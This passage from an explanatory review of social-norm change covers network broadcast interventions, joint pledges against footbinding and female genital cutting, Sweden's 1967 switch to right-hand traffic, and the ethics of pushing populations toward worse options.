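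The broadcaster also checks everyone's actions and opinions at regular intervals, and stops sending the message to a person if it is certain that no adopter will go back and that everyone who hasn't adopted still will. In simulations on the Malawi network, this roughly halved the total effort (the number of recipients added up over time) without slowing adoption. The reduction was smaller in networks of 200 people, about 5% on random networks and between 6% and 26% on small-world ones.

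Raineri and colleagues warn against stopping the broadcast as soon as everyone has adopted, because opinions lag behind actions and some people might go back. In their model this can happen only if people's weights differ. A recipient who acts mainly on opinions may have friends who adopted just to match others and still dislike the innovation. When the message stops, that recipient hears those friends' opinions again and may go back. If everyone has the same weights, nobody goes back, because anyone who adopted must have heard opinions favourable enough to keep an adopter from going back, and adopting then made their own opinion more favourable.

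These are all simulations, and they assume a message strong enough to outweigh the influence of all a person's friends. The nearest field evidence, the Saudi experiment on women's work, suggests a more modest approach. Telling men one true fact about what their neighbours thought led more of them to sign their wives up for a job service.

### Public pledges

A pledge lets people switch together, which the basic coordination game does not allow. In the example of the ten colleagues who all wear suits and would rather not, with α = 0.5, each has nine contacts and needs four of them to switch first. If five people agree to switch on the same day, each of them sees four others who have switched and has no reason to go back. The remaining five each see five people who have switched, so they follow.

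Members of such a group lose at first, because each earned 1 before the switch and earns 1.5 × 4/9, or 0.67, just after it. A group of seven breaks even, because each member sees six adopters and earns 1, and a group of eight or more gains immediately. A pledge by five people therefore requires some trust that others will follow, and a larger pledge requires less. Making the pledge take effect only once enough people have signed removes most of the risk. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) makes a similar argument for coordination mechanisms in general, which can start an innovation spreading without any initial group of users.

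The Chinese associations against footbinding relied on joint pledges, and campaigners against female genital cutting in Senegal took a similar approach. In 1997, women in the village of Malicounda Bambara publicly renounced the practice after an education programme by the organisation Tostan. Later declarations brought together groups of villages whose families intermarry, in line with the marriage-market theory.

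Neither case isolates the effect of the pledge. In China, cheap factory cloth was reducing the value of girls' handwork while the associations were growing. In Senegal, the villages that declared had chosen to take part, the declarations followed a long education programme, and the country banned cutting in 1999. Parents who have publicly renounced a practice also have a reason to hide it if they continue. To measure what the pledge adds, researchers could give the same education to many villages and invite a random half of them to make a joint declaration. They would then need to compare cutting rates using evidence that doesn't depend on parents' answers, such as the henna on girls' toenails in the Sudan study.

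### Switching by law

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of voters had chosen to stay on the left, but parliament decided on the change in 1963. Sweden's land neighbours, Norway and Finland, already drove on the right.

Gradual adoption was impossible here. When two drivers choose different sides, both can lose their lives. Let c be the loss to each person from a mismatch. Adopting is then the better choice when

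(1 + α)p − c(1 − p) > (1 − p) − cp, or p > (1 + c)/(2 + α + 2c).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 40% if c = 0 and 49.9% if c = 100. As c grows, the threshold approaches one half and the advantage hardly matters. With driving, for instance, a committed minority can't switch to the other side of the road to set an example, and sensible people don't try it by mistake.

The law worked mainly by changing what people expected. Once every driver expected everyone else to drive on the right from that morning, driving on the right was the best response even without a fine. The same expectation kept the new rule in place afterwards. A fine can also help by lowering the adoption threshold, as a subsidy does. *The spread of technological innovations* models this pressure as a payoff loss for anyone who departs from what an outside authority promotes.

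Some voters in the referendum may have opposed the change because they thought that rebuilding junctions and replacing buses would cost more than it was worth. Their votes would then reflect high cost rather than lock-in, and the result does not show that driving on the left was popular for its own sake. The quick change also does not show that laws can end any norm, because everybody can see which side a car is on, and drivers who break the rule put themselves in danger. A family that continues cutting in private is neither seen nor endangered in this way, so a ban may change what people admit more than what they do.

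### When a cascade stops or reverses

Most of these calculations assume that everyone has the same payoffs. Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr argued in 2020 that ordinary differences between people can severely limit how far a change spreads, even if everyone is influenced by others. They also found that campaigns work better when they target a cross-section of the population rather than the people easiest to persuade.

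For example, suppose a population of 100 consists of 30 eager people who adopt once 25% of the population has, 40 undecided people who adopt once 40% has, and 30 reluctant people who adopt once 75% has. A campaign has enough money to persuade 25 people to adopt for good.

| Whom the campaign persuades | Who follows | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 25 eager people | The other 5 eager people | 30% |
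| 25 people in proportion to the three groups | Everyone | 100% |
| 25 reluctant people | Everyone | 100% |

The first campaign makes the worst mistake, which is spending its money on people who would have followed anyway. The third may cost more because reluctant people are harder to persuade. The second avoids the first's mistake, and its organizers don't need to know who is eager.

Group identity can be a bigger obstacle to change. In a 2022 study, Sönke Ehret and colleagues ran an experiment around the 2020 US elections that paid participants for making the same choice as others. When the choices had neutral labels, groups moved quickly to a new norm after the incentives changed. When the same choices carried partisan images, groups settled into costly disagreement, although the images did not affect earnings. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions* describes a German experiment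 in which students were told that most of their peers were vegetarian and would observe their next meal. The message had no overall effect, and men ate more meat.

This undermines a central assumption of the committed-minority model, that another adopter never makes anyone less willing to adopt. If people want to differ from the other party, adopters in that party make them less willing to adopt, so a campaign can lose support overall if it wins over the wrong people first. *Scaling Up Change*, a review of social norms and climate action, likewise lists mixed preferences, network structure and the link between a behaviour and a group's identity among the factors that determine whether a norm spreads.

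### Using the same methods for a worse option

The methods do not require the new option to be better. With a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and everyone dealing with everyone, a committed minority of 20% can impose an option worth half as much as the current one, compared with 19.5% for an equally good option. Trend-following can also spread a worse option. When people see three others, two adopters are enough for any α between −0.5 and 1, so the one-in-nine condition is the same whether the new option is worth 40% less than the status quo or 60% more. Raineri and colleagues point out that their method for finding the smallest minority can also help identify where a population is vulnerable to manipulation.

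They call direct control of people "often infeasible or unethical", which is partly why they turn to broadcasts. Ye and colleagues also see ethical problems in controlling some people and rearranging others' contacts, and prefer public campaigns about trends and visible adopters. A campaign that tells people truthfully what their neighbours do or think leaves the decision to them. The broadcaster with feedback is harder to defend ethically, because it has to know everyone's private opinion and replaces what people hear from their friends.

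People's later approval of an intervention doesn't show that it was justified. In the 2022 model, people come to favour whatever they do, so a population pushed into the worse option would end up preferring it too. An intervention has to be justified by what people wanted beforehand, or by benefits that can be measured without asking whether they like the result.
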